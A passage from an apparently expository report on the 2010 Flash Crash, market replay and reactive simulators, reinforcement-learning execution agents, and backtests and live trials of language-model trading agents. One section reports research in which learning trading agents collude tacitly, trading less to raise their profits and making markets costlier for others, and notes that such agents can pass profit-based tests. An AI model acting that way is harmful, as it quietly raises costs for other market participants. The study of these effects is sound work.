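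Aldrich and colleagues suggest another possible reason for the recovery. At about the time the crash started, reports of SPY trades began reaching the public data feed late, and the delay kept growing. When it reached 90 seconds, the feed began to label the late trades as delayed, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. Traders might have withdrawn because they couldn't trust the data and returned once the labels cleared up the confusion. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary, and the regulators did not think data delays were the main cause. Because the halt and the relabelling came so close together, the timing of a single recovery can't show which was responsible, or whether both were needed.

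### When every firm's safety pause triggered at once

While the E-mini was recovering, a second crisis began in individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop if prices moved beyond a set limit, so that someone could check for a mistake before trading resumed. The fall in the index triggered many of these pauses at about 2:45.

The people in charge then had to decide whether to restart trading. In interviews, they told the regulators that they had wondered whether the prices were data errors, whether their firms were near their risk limits, and whether their computers could handle the volume. Some feared that a catastrophe had happened that they hadn't heard about. They also worried that exchanges would cancel trades made at extreme prices. If a firm bought a share at a very low price and sold a related one as a hedge, it would be left with only the sale if the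 exchange cancelled the purchase.

Some firms offered worse prices or smaller quantities, and a significant number withdrew altogether. The dealers who normally fill small investors' orders themselves started sending most of them to the exchanges, where there were now few buyers. Many of those orders were stop orders that the fall had triggered.

Market makers in shares, unlike those in the E-mini, had to quote both a buying and a selling price at all times. They could meet this obligation with stub quotes, which are offers to buy or sell at prices so extreme, such as buying at one cent or selling at $100,000, that nobody expects them to trade. When the real orders ran out, only stub quotes were left. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50.

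Such prices were rare, since more than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price. But more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 stocks and funds, were at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 price, and the exchanges later cancelled them all.

A pause of this kind looks good in a backtest. Suppose 20 firms each supply 5% of the buy orders for a share, and each stops trading if the share falls by 5%. When one firm tests its pause on recorded prices, it avoids some losses, and the other 19 firms' orders remain in the record. In live trading, a 5% fall would remove all the buy orders at once, which no firm's own test would show.

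The evidence on individual shares is weaker than the evidence on the E-mini. It relies heavily on what firms told the regulators, and Varma objected that the report supported too few of their statements with data. Most of the report's figures for individual shares cover intervals of a minute or more. If a share's price collapsed and its buy orders disappeared within the same minute, the data would not show which happened first. Still, trades at one cent would be difficult to explain unless nearly all the usual buyers had left.

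### Broken links between markets

Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* focuses on arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. When heavy selling makes the E-mini slightly cheap, they buy it and sell SPY or the underlying shares. This passes the selling on to buyers in every market where SPY or the shares trade. Menkveld (2017) explains that if the arbitrageurs stop, a large seller can reach only the buyers in its own market.

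Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that arbitrage broke down at about 2:44:27 and did not return until 2:53:33. The E-mini had already been falling for more than three minutes when the breakdown began, so it can't explain how the crash started. But it came before the steepest part of the fall, and a loss of outside buyers plausibly explains why the price then fell 1.7% in 15 seconds. INSEAD Knowledge reports a similar pattern in individual shares, where the first to show different prices on different exchanges were also the first to crash. Menkveld and Yueshen describe the evidence as suggestive.

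Aldrich and colleagues suspect that arbitrageurs stopped collecting easy profits because they ran into position limits. The firms that guarantee a trader's deals set these limits on its holdings in each market. Normally, prices move up and down, so an arbitrageur's purchases and sales in each market roughly cancel out. On May 6 the E-mini kept falling, so arbitrageurs had to keep buying E-minis and selling shares, and their positions grew in both markets until some probably had to stop. A technical failure is less likely, because Aldrich and colleagues found that price signals were still travelling normally between Chicago and New Jersey until the halt. The position-limit explanation remains a conjecture, because nobody has published the limits or the arbitrageurs' positions.

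### Signs of trouble before 2:32

Easley, López de Prado (a co-author of the deflated Sharpe ratio) and O'Hara argued in 2011 that the market was already fragile hours earlier. They study what they call order-flow toxicity, the risk that market makers are trading with people who know more than they do. Their measure divides trading into buckets of equal volume *V*, estimates how much of each bucket came from buyers (*B*) and how much from sellers (*S*), and averages the imbalance over *n* buckets:

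VPIN = (1/*n*) × Σ |*B* − *S*| / *V*

If buyers initiated the trades for 35,000 of the 50,000 contracts in a bucket and sellers initiated the trades for the other 15,000, the bucket's imbalance is 0.4. A market maker who sees such one-sided trading is likely to lose money and has good reason to leave the market.

Kirilenko and colleagues summarise the result as abnormal levels of toxicity in the hours before the crash. That agrees with the drop of more than half in waiting E-mini buy orders before the program started. It also helps explain why the company's earlier sale of 75,000 contracts went smoothly and this one did not, although the earlier sale was also much slower. We can't tell from one crash how often high readings occur without a crash following.

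Market stress alone was probably not enough to cause the crash. Aldrich and colleagues compare it with August 9, 2011, when the exchange handled a record number of messages and the E-mini followed a similar path through the same part of the afternoon but did not suddenly collapse. The comparison involves only one other day, but it suggests that another factor contributed on May 6.

### The seller's defence

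Waddell & Reed denied that its program was to blame. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, the company said that it was one of about 250 firms trading E-minis during the fall, that the market normally absorbs trades of that size easily, and that the E-mini had rallied while the company was selling.

The company gave its trading data to Nanex, a firm that sells and analyses market data. According to aiCIO, Nanex concluded that most of the selling took place after the low, during the rebound. This is consistent with the regulators' figures, in which 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts were sold after the halt. The program could still have contributed to the fall, because it had already sold 35,000 contracts when the price reached its low.

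Nanex's stronger objection is that the program never took liquidity, meaning that it only placed sell orders above the market price and waited for buyers. Nanex made this claim in an email exchange with a co-author of the Kirilenko paper, which was reproduced on the trading forum NexusFi. If so, somebody had to choose to buy every contract the program sold, and it could hardly have been competing with high-frequency traders to sell to the last buyers in the order book.

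Menkveld and Yueshen also obtained data from Waddell & Reed. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the sell orders were limit orders and half were market orders. This contradicts Nanex, because market orders take liquidity. The program's order records should settle the disagreement, but they aren't public. Even passive sell orders can push a price down, because other traders react to them.

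Aldrich and colleagues, who examined the full order book and not just completed trades, agree with the regulators. They find the data consistent with a large, badly timed sale in a stressed market. They also built the kind of simulation Varma had asked for, with two high-frequency traders and a third participant representing everyone else. In the simulation, crashes became more likely as high-frequency traders made up more of the market, and prices could fall a long way without news once the other participants had left. This shows that the mechanism can produce a crash but doesn't prove that it caused this one, and Aldrich and colleagues say that other models might fit as well.

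### The case against Navinder Sarao

Nearly five years after the crash, US authorities accused another trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to it. Sarao traded E-minis from his parents' house near Heathrow Airport. Prosecutors said he had used a program for spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. The program typically placed 600 sell orders at each of four prices a little above the best offer, and moved them with the market so that they would not fill. Other traders would see heavy selling interest and expect the price to fall.

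He pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, according to Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016). The original charges had carried a combined maximum of 380 years in prison, but in January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, partly because he had helped the government catch others. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) says only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash. His guilty plea is good evidence that he tried to mislead other traders, but it is not good evidence of how far he moved the price.

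Aldrich and colleagues examined that question using data from 34 trading days between April 2010 and August 2011. They estimated that adding 2,400 sell orders at those price levels changes the E-mini's price by no more than about 0.02 basis points over the next two minutes, whereas the price fell by about 500 basis points in the crash. The order book did contain unusually many sell orders far from the best price that afternoon, but it had looked similar on several days in late April and early May when no crash followed. Aldrich and colleagues conclude that Sarao's orders are highly unlikely to have caused the crash, and that even if the orders did cause it, he could not have foreseen it.

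This is persuasive about typical effects, but an average over 34 mostly ordinary days is weak evidence about a few minutes when the book was almost empty. Aldrich and colleagues accept that some algorithms may have been monitoring imbalances deep in the book, and that nobody can now disprove that those signals led other traders to leave. Investigators don't have the code that was running that day and can't rerun the afternoon without Sarao, or without Waddell & Reed.

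### An execution tool that followed its instructions

The Flash Crash is a limited precedent for the failure of backtested strategies. The program that sold the E-minis was a tool for executing orders, not predicting prices, and clients could choose this kind of tool from a menu. CFTC testimony describes an investor selecting settings such as the time allowed, the largest share of volume and how much of the order others can see, then clicking "OK". Nothing in the regulators' report shows that anyone had approved the program based on a backtest, and choosing the best of many backtests played no known part in the crash.

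A backtest would have missed the market's response to the program's sales. If the company had replayed the program on data from the three previous days, the program would have taken over two hours to sell the 75,000 contracts. The 9% rule would have looked slow and safe, because the recorded volume would not have risen in response to the sales and the recorded buyers would all have stayed.

Every important rule that day had an ordinary purpose. The 9% target was meant to keep the seller inconspicuous, the fast traders' inventory limits protected them from large losses, and firms paused their systems to guard against errors. As far as the records show, most of these rules worked as their owners intended. A certificate that a fast trader would never hold more than a few thousand contracts, or that a market maker would stop trading after a sharp fall, could have remained true throughout the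 crash, but it would not have established who would buy when all these firms reached their limits together.

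## Experiments in replayed and simulated markets

Researchers can rerun a simulated market as often as they like, with and without a particular order, which is impossible in a real market. How much they learn depends on whether the other traders' orders come from the historical record, as in market replay, or from artificial traders, as in a reactive simulator. A third design keeps the recorded prices and adds a formula for market impact.

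### What happens after one large order

The earlier purchase of 1,000 shares at $100.00 and $100.05 would leave a best offer of, say, $100.10. Ten seconds later, the record may contain a new offer of 300 shares at $100.00, from a seller who saw other shares offered at that price on the original day. Market replay repeats that offer, although a real seller who saw a best offer of $100.10 would probably ask for more. Offers like this pull the price back to its historical path.

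An environment with an impact formula calculates how far the algorithm's purchase should move the price and adds that amount to later recorded prices. If the shift is 4 cents and halves every five minutes, the algorithm pays an extra 2 cents a share when it buys again five minutes later. This discourages it from trading too much. But the formula gives the same shift whether market makers are competing for business or about to withdraw.

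In a reactive simulator, the artificial traders can respond to the best offer of $100.10. Sellers may undercut it, trend followers may buy, and market makers may raise their prices. Where the price settles depends on the rules the programmer gave these traders.

### The same test in ABIDES

Balch and colleagues ran both replay and a reactive market in one program, ABIDES. *ABIDES* (Byrd, Hybinette and Balch, 2019) describes the program as an open-source simulator in which the exchange and every trader are separate programs that communicate only through messages modelled on Nasdaq's. It delays each message to account for the trader's distance from the exchange and computing time. Each trader also has its own stream of random numbers, so an extra order from one trader doesn't alter the random choices of the others. If the others act differently in a run with the extra order, they must be responding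 to its effect on the market.

For the replay test, Balch and colleagues used an hour of recorded orders in one stock. In each of 200 runs, they placed a single market order, at a different moment, for twice the number of shares waiting at the best price. Half the orders were purchases and half were sales. The mid price jumped and then drifted back towards its recorded path, faster after sales than after purchases. Larger orders, up to ten times the number of shares at the best price, moved the price further and for longer.

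The reactive market had 100 "zero-intelligence" traders, which decide at random whether to buy or sell and set their prices around a noisy estimate of the stock's value. This time the test order took every share on offer within 1% of the best price. Over 100 pairs of runs, one with the order and one without, the price settled at a new level after the order.

Balch and colleagues attribute the lasting change mainly to the traders' holdings. Each trader values an extra share less the more shares it already has, so after selling to the test algorithm, traders required a higher price for their remaining shares. Some traders also accept the best available price when it is close enough to their own, so a change in the quotes changes what they do next.

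The two tests used different order sizes, markets and units of time, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from traders' reactions. The lasting impact follows from an assumption about how traders value shares. Balch and colleagues do not conclude that either method is better, but they note that lasting impact agrees more closely with existing models.

Byrd and colleagues instead filled the simulator with 100 traders who received noisy reports of a stock's historical price and traded towards it, so they responded to the test order but also pulled the price back towards its historical level. In a simulation of IBM shares on September 30, 2008, a single large purchase still affected prices for a significant period. The buyer made an average paper profit of $2.14 a share when it took 30% of the shares on offer near the best price, but $1.60 when it tried to buy 190% of that number.

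### Training with impact costs

A test environment can also change what an algorithm learns. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and comes to prefer those that earn the most reward, so if trading is too cheap in training, it may learn to trade constantly. In *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, Abbade and Costa (2026) trained five standard learning algorithms on the Nasdaq 100 stocks, using daily data from 2010 onwards. One version of each algorithm paid a flat 10 basis points on every trade. The other paid costs that rose with order size, and its trades shifted later prices by an amount that halved every five trading days.

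The table shows results on later data for two of the algorithms, TD3 and PPO. "Tuned" means that Abbade and Costa also searched for the best training settings.

| Algorithm | Cost rule | Daily turnover | Total return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, untuned | Flat | 19% | 22% | 0.8 |
| TD3, untuned | Impact | 1% | 18% | 0.9 |
| TD3, tuned | Flat | 4% | 24% | 0.9 |
| TD3, tuned | Impact | 3% | 30% | 1.1 |
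| PPO, tuned | Flat | 1.3% | 34% | 1.06 |
| PPO, tuned | Impact | 1.1% | 25% | 1.03 |

Untuned TD3 changed its behaviour the most, and its trading costs fell from $200,000 a day to $8,000. At 10 basis points, $200,000 pays for $200 million of trading, which implies a portfolio of about $1 billion. With impact costs, the program traded about $10 million a day at an average of 8 basis points, so nearly all of the saving came from trading less.

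Using impact costs instead of flat costs did not reliably improve performance. In a second environment, where the algorithms could borrow money and sell short, the change raised one algorithm's Sharpe ratio from −2.1 to 0.3 and lowered another's from −0.5 to −1.2. A firm that chose its algorithm using flat costs could easily choose a different one after switching to impact costs.

The differences in return are much less certain than the fall in turnover. Abbade and Costa's total and annual returns imply a test period of about 19 months, over which luck alone gives a Sharpe ratio a standard deviation of about 0.8. They tuned the programs on data up to January 2025, so the test period seems to overlap with the tuning data by several months. They ran only one backtest for each combination of algorithm, cost rule and settings. They also did not take programs trained under flat costs and test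 them under impact costs, which is the comparison that matters most to a firm about to trade live.

Abbade and Costa's cost model, which they call nonlinear, shifts the price in proportion to order size, so only the total dollar cost is nonlinear. Under a square-root formula, small orders would cost relatively more. With either formula, the underlying prices are historical and rival traders don't react to the program.

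### Unresponsive order flow in 2026

Two papers from October 2026 state this limitation. In *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution*, Ardaiz, Budati and Habibnia (2026) trained programs to sell 20 bitcoin within about 50 minutes. They call their replay "frictionless" because the programs' sales do not affect later prices or order books.

The order was about as large as the whole visible market. The ten best price levels held a median of 20.9 units in total, and in 46% of the five-minute intervals they held less than the order. Yet selling everything at once cost an average of only 0.21 basis points, less than selling in equal batches (0.39) and less than any of the programs under the original training settings (0.95 to 1.15). The ten levels were very close together in price, and the replay added little extra cost for units sold beyond them.

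After Ardaiz and colleagues changed how the programs explored actions during training, one design reached an average cost of 0.01 basis points. They say this is not evidence of trading skill, because a program can sell at almost exactly the starting price only if nobody responds to its sales.

Lejmi (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books*, trained programs to offer buying and selling prices on Polymarket, an exchange for contracts that pay out if a named event happens. The recorded traders could trade with the programs' offers, but they never changed their own prices or withdrew in response. Lejmi partly fixed this by adding one trader that learns and adapts. In thin order books like Polymarket's, a new offer can be a large share of all the offers available, so real traders have more reason to respond to it.

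Lejmi chose replay because recorded orders include those of the better-informed traders who cost market makers money. Simulators that generate prices and orders separately can make market making look too profitable. Lejmi's programs lost money on average in most tests, and none showed a reliable profit on markets not used in training.

In earlier work that Lejmi built on, a program facing recorded orders chose not to trade 61% to 98% of the time. When Lejmi removed the option of not trading, the program offered prices so far from the market that nobody accepted them. So although replay understates the cost of a large market order, it can be a harder test for a market maker than a simulator full of uninformed traders.

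### Simulators that learn from recorded orders

A generative market model is meant to combine real data with responsive traders. Researchers train a neural network to predict the next order, much as a language model predicts the next word, instead of writing rules for each trader.

In *TradeFM*, Kawawa-Beaudan, Sood and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on records from more than 9,000 US stocks. They turn each event into one of 16,384 codes. Each code specifies whether the order is to buy or sell, whether the trader is placing or cancelling it, and one of 16 ranges each for price, size and waiting time. The model predicts the next code from up to 1,024 earlier ones. A matching engine carries out the predicted order, updates the book and returns the new state to the model, which predicts another order. A user can insert orders into this loop, and later predictions will depend on them.

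*MarS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines two models. One predicts individual orders, and the other predicts a whole minute of trading at a time. The second model represents each minute as an image whose pixels give the number of orders of each type, price and size. A user can request a scenario, such as a sudden price rise. The program generates several possible versions of the next minute and keeps the one that fits the request best. This is useful for creating rare conditions, but it could distort a test of market impact. If the user requests a calm market, the program may discard the versions in which other traders react strongly to the user's order.

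Researchers mostly check these models against statistical patterns found in nearly all markets. Large price changes are more common than in a normal distribution, volatile periods cluster together, and the direction of one return is hard to predict from the one before. Both models reproduce these patterns. Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues also compared the distribution of TradeFM's ten-second returns with real data. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions was 1.3 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for an established statistical model. TradeFM did slightly worse than that model on the same measure for bid-ask spreads, which matter more to the cost of a trade.

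In one example of responses to new orders, Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues added buy or sell orders for one stock at ten times the usual rate. The price rose after the buy orders and fell after the sell orders. This test is very easy to pass, because a large number of sell orders will use up the waiting buy orders in any working order book.

### Right statistics, wrong response

A model can match all the recorded statistics and still respond wrongly to a kind of order that never occurred in the data. For example, two simulators could be identical except that in the second, every seller withdraws if anyone tries to buy 5% of the daily volume within a minute. If the historical data contain no such order, both simulators fit the data equally well, but a large enough test order would empty the sell side of the order book only in the second.

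The model can also be wrong about common orders. A fund's records overstate the impact of its purchases if it buys before price rises it expected, and a model trained on recorded orders has the same problem. If the price rises by an average of 21 basis points after large purchases, but the purchases cause only 5 of them, the model will predict a rise of about 21 even when a test algorithm buys with no reason to expect one.

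This error could make a bad strategy look profitable. A program trained in such a simulator might learn to buy, wait for the other simulated traders to push the price up, and sell to them. In a live market, the price would not rise the other 16 basis points.

*M3* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) better tests how a simulated market responds to orders. The researchers trained a generative model on about 32 billion order events in 800 Chinese stocks, then inserted metaorders of different sizes and let the simulated traders respond. Impact grew as order size to the power 0.532 for purchases and 0.524 for sales, close to the square-root law's exponent of 0.5. The researchers did not program this relationship into the model, so its appearance is good evidence that the model learned something real about how markets respond on average.

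The test covered only small, short orders. Each simulation lasted five minutes, and the inserted orders were meant to make up between 0.1% and 1% of trading in that time. If trading is spread evenly over China's four-hour trading day, the largest order was only about 0.02% of daily volume. AQR's average order was nearly 60 times larger as a share of daily volume. A simulation could also have the right exponent but the wrong constant, and the constant matters just as much to the cost.

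A stronger test would compare the simulator with real orders that are not based on a forecast, like the random ones that Capital Fund Management sent. Even that test would cover only the order sizes that the firm was willing to send.

### When several traders learn together

In most of the experiments so far, one algorithm learns while the rest of the market follows the historical record or fixed rules. Dou, Goldstein and Ji instead let several informed traders learn at the same time. According to *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024), the market makers in their simulation set prices by a fixed rule, and the informed traders use reinforcement learning to decide how much to buy or sell.

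The traders learned to trade less on their information than they would have under competition, and so earned higher profits. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes this as collusion without agreement, communication or intent. This behavior made prices less informative and the market less liquid.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two ways in which this happens. In the first, traders hold back because a rival would punish them for trading more. Farmer's model of a known price rise shows why this can work. If a lone trader would earn 100, two traders who split that trader's position earn 50 each, and two who compete earn about 44 each. A trader who breaks the arrangement by taking the position that maximizes its own profit earns 56 that day. If the other trader responds by competing too, both earn about 44 a day from then on. The cheater gains 6 once and loses nearly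 6 on each later day, so two days of retaliation are enough to make cheating unprofitable.

In the second, the traders share a bias in how they learn, which the researchers call "artificial stupidity". For example, large orders may be profitable on average but happen to lose money the first few times. A program that stops placing them too soon will keep trading in small amounts. If all its rivals learn in the same way, they will do the same, without any need for threats.

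Punishment arose only when prices were not too efficient and the informed traders' advantage was not too large, while the shared bias persisted even in efficient markets. The shared bias also seems more likely to matter on a large exchange, because programs with the same bias don't need to notice one another. To punish a rival, a trader has to notice that someone has traded too much, which is difficult in a market with thousands of accounts, such as the E-mini.

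Neither effect would show up in replay, because recorded traders don't retaliate or learn. A program tested alone would learn to take the lone trader's full position, and in Farmer's model two such programs trading in the same market would earn nothing until they adapted. Colluding programs, by contrast, could pass any test based on their own profits while making trading more expensive for everyone else.

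The results also depend on which participants can learn. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* cites work by Cont and Xiong in which the market makers learn instead and end up with wider spreads than competition would produce. An algorithm that is profitable against market makers with fixed rules might not be against ones that learn.

### Choosing the simulated rivals

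The best argument for simulators is that they can reveal failures before anyone risks money. Ardaiz and colleagues didn't need a realistic market to find one such failure and a fix for it. They trained one design 100 times, and 11 of the resulting programs never chose to sell anything in any of 500 tests. A developer who trained the design once would probably have missed this, but 20 runs would have given a 90% chance of seeing it at least once. The fix was a different exploration schedule, which eliminated the problem under the original reward.

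Simulators can also create situations that have never occurred. In the example of the 20 firms that each stop trading after a 5% fall, a simulator running 20 copies of the program would show all the buy orders disappearing together. Such a failure is informative even if the simulator is crude, because the developer can trace which orders caused it and check whether real firms follow similar rules. If they don't, the failure may be an artifact of the simulation.

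Passing a simulation is harder to interpret than failing one, because the result applies only to the mix of traders simulated. If a program survives 300 independent simulations without a serious loss, a developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate against that mix is below about 1%. In the forced-selling example, a 1% shock grew to 1.5% with ten similar funds but to about 6% with 30. A developer who assumed ten funds might never see the larger fall, however many simulations they ran.

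Simulating a market with simple random traders is a particularly weak test, because their mistakes are independent and tend to cancel out. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* notes that programs trained on similar data, or running the same model, may make the same mistakes at the same time. So a market that works well with 100 random traders may not work with 100 copies of one learning program.

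One response is to search for the rivals that cause the most trouble. Lejmi describes work by Spooner and Savani in which a market maker trains against an opponent that controls the simulated market's settings, which makes the market maker less dependent on any one set of assumptions. This is a tougher test than a fixed population of rivals, but the opponent can only change the settings that the researchers give it. For example, it can't produce a spiral of forced selling if the simulated funds can't borrow.

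## Tests of language-model trading agents

A language-model trading agent is a program that asks a large language model, like those behind chatbots, what to buy and sell. Instead of following a fixed rule such as the moving-average crossover, it sends the model a written description of the market and carries out the reply. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tests a typical design, which trades once every five trading days:

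1. After the market closes, the program collects prices and the headlines published before the close.
2. It writes a prompt that describes the state of the market, the agent's cash and positions, and each of 56 large US stocks. A stock's entry gives its recent returns, some technical indicators, up to three headlines and a score for how positive its news is.
3. The model replies with a list of orders in a format the program can read, such as buying one stock up to 10% of the account and selling half of another. An empty list means no trades.
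4. The program fills the orders at the next morning's opening prices and deducts costs.

A language model's output is partly random, so the same agent can trade differently on the same data. In Wang's tests, two runs of one model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst of six models were only 8.7 points apart in 2026, so one run per model isn't enough to rank most of them.

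### A model that remembers the test period

A language model trained in 2025 has learned from a great deal of text about 2022, possibly including reports of which stocks rose. It can therefore do well in a backtest on old prices by recalling what happened instead of predicting it, a problem called training-data leakage. A moving-average rule contains no information about 2022, although its developer may remember what happened that year.

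Wang measured memorization by asking the models how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving them any data. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, gave answers that had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.55. For 2022, the correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.06 for the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

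Memory of the test period did not visibly help the agents trade. Wang ran many of the tests twice, once with real names and dates and once with aliases. Returns were 1.3 points higher with real names, but the agents also took more market risk in those runs, and GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts did not improve. Aliases are only a partial safeguard, because a model could still recognize the crash of early 2020 from how fast prices fell.

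Researchers can avoid the problem by testing a model only on prices from after its training, but that often leaves just a few months of data. They can also train models on text from before a chosen date. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) found that such models generalized better than ordinary ones, in a test limited to five large US technology stocks.

The prompt can also leak future information. Many backtests match headlines to prices by calendar date, so a headline from 4:05 p.m. appears beside the 4:00 p.m. closing price. Wang used 2026 data to test a simple rule that bought a stock after good earnings news and sold it short after bad news. The rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade with headlines matched by date, but lost 6.7 basis points per trade when it could use each headline only after publication and had to trade at the next opening price.

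The choice of stocks can have a similar effect. An equal investment in each of Wang's 56 stocks returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The list contains today's large companies, so it leaves out companies that were large then but have since shrunk.

Wang corrected for these effects in 91 runs, which covered a rising market in 2026, a falling one in 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. No run earned significantly more than its exposure to the market and to broad styles, such as growth stocks, would explain. On average, the runs earned 2.3% a year less than that exposure would explain, with a 95% interval from 4.7% less to 0.1% more. A single run would have needed to earn about 14% a year more to be significant, so the average is better evidence than any one run. In a separate comparison, two of the models earned about as much without headlines,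 or with another company's headlines, as with the right ones. The models were small to mid-size, so larger ones might do better.

### What published studies document

Most studies of these agents document far fewer precautions. In *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) graded 18 studies on six threats to validity. The table shows five of these threats and, for each one, leaves out studies to which it did not apply.

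| What the study should document | Studies | Fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When each piece of information became available | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Whether the model could remember the test period | 16 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| How the researchers chose the assets | 14 | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| Trading costs | 14 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| How they chose the final version, and how much repeated runs varied | 16 | 0 | 15 | 1 |

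The sixth question was whether a study reported results for at least two kinds of market conditions, such as rising and falling prices. Xu and colleagues count four studies that did, although they mark six in their table. Of ten eligible studies that used real market prices, eight had no continuous test of a year or longer.

Some of the gaps could easily have inflated the reported returns. FinMem's developers chose the agent's risk setting by comparing returns in the test period. For another agent, FinCon, developers considered only stocks with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods, so the selection depended partly on news coverage during the test. Xu and colleagues found no study that applied the deflated Sharpe ratio, the PBO or any other correction for the number of versions tried. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that agents searching for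 trading signals can fit historical noise just as older methods do.

Some studies may have taken precautions even where the table shows zero, because full marks required a study to document every applicable experiment. A study could have handled timing correctly without describing how. Xu and colleagues picked the 18 studies by judgement, so the counts are not estimates for the whole field.

Ye and colleagues reproduced TradingAgents, a system in which several language models play roles such as analyst and risk manager, on five stocks over one year. Its Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after, though luck could easily produce either figure over a single year. Xu and colleagues cite this result as an example of how much costs can matter, but add that the published results are not detailed enough to reconstruct the ratio or account for all the costs.

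*Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026) reports a much larger gap. An agent that traded the S&P 500, bitcoin and ether once a week from May 2021 to May 2026 returned 96.5% in total under ideal execution and 13.6% under realistic execution with risk limits. Despite the paper's title, this agent followed fixed rules and did not use a language model.

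The risk limits don't explain the gap either. Xue describes the ideal case as the same agent with easier execution, and the largest drawdowns in the two cases were almost identical, at 36.5% and 36.6%. The realistic case added commissions, delays, worse prices, and partly filled or rejected orders. When Xue removed the risk limits but kept realistic execution, the return fell further, to 7.5%, and rejected orders rose from 62 to 221.

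Even so, 83 percentage points is a poor estimate of how much live trading would reduce returns. The assets are very liquid, and someone trading small amounts once a week would not normally have dozens of orders rejected. Rejected orders also change the agent's portfolio, so much of the difference could come from missing a few large moves in bitcoin. On Xue's artificial price data, switching to realistic execution lowered the return only from 48.6% to 42.3%.

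Xue tested language models separately, over 52 weekly decisions with the same three assets. Five models lost between 12.5% and 30.8%, while a rule-based agent gained 1.5%.

### Trials on live markets

A forward trial avoids training-data leakage because the agent has to decide before anyone knows the outcome. In the best-known one, Alpha Arena, the research firm Nof1 had six models trade cryptocurrency derivatives with real money. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, each model received $10,000 and numerical market data, and traded on the exchange Hyperliquid without human intervention.

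ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances after trading from October 18 to November 3, 2025:

| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | 22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* puts GPT-5's loss slightly higher, at more than 62%.

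Seventeen days is far too short to rank the models by skill. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 would still lose money in about 41% of 17-day trials, and a strategy with no edge would make money in about half. The size of the losses is more informative, because an agent that loses more than half its money in 17 days must have taken large risks, whatever its skill.

Nof1 moved to US stocks for its next round, season 1.5. *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments* lists eight models with $10,000 each and an official start on November 20. Finviz's *Elon Musk's Grok 4.20 Beats OpenAI, Google Models In Live Stock Trading* says Grok 4.20 finished with about $11,060 and was reportedly the only model to make a profit. Those figures come from a social-media post with a screenshot of the leaderboard. The screenshot shows Grok variants in four of the top six places,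 although only two of the eight models were Grok versions. Some models must therefore have had several entries, which made it more likely that one of those entries would do well by luck.

Other forward trials used live data without sending real orders. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) gave models live prices, news and social-media signals and had them manage simulated portfolios for 50 days. Xu and colleagues note that it left out fees and bid-ask spreads. DeepFund, which ran in March and April 2025 and continued into the second quarter, also left out fees. Agent Market Arena combined four agent designs with five models and tracked their trading in two stocks and two cryptocurrencies in August and September 2025. These trials kept future information out of the agents' data, but they could not show what the trades would have earned after costs.

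The largest trial with real money involved thousands of agents. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe two systems that their own laboratory built. On the first, DX Terminal Pro, users put 4,984 ether into 3,505 accounts, which traded 12 memecoins (cryptocurrencies based on jokes or internet trends) from February 26 to March 18, 2026. Every account used the same model, Qwen3-235B, but account owners provided their own settings and instructions.

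Only 16.2% of the accounts made a profit, and the median account ended with about 49% of its money. Fees could explain much of this. Each trade cost 2.3%, so an account that bought and then sold with its whole balance 15 times would have lost about half its money even if prices had not moved. Users withdrew 92% of all the ether they had deposited, which suggests that the larger accounts did much better than the median.

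The second system, DXAP, has run on Hyperliquid prices since June 2026, mostly with simulated accounts of $10,000. In one week in August, 15% of its active agents were in profit, compared with 53% of a sample of ordinary traders on the exchange. The researchers drew that sample from a leaderboard, so it may overstate how well ordinary traders do. But most of the agents had simulated fills, which favored them by leaving out market impact.

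### Large orders and rare events

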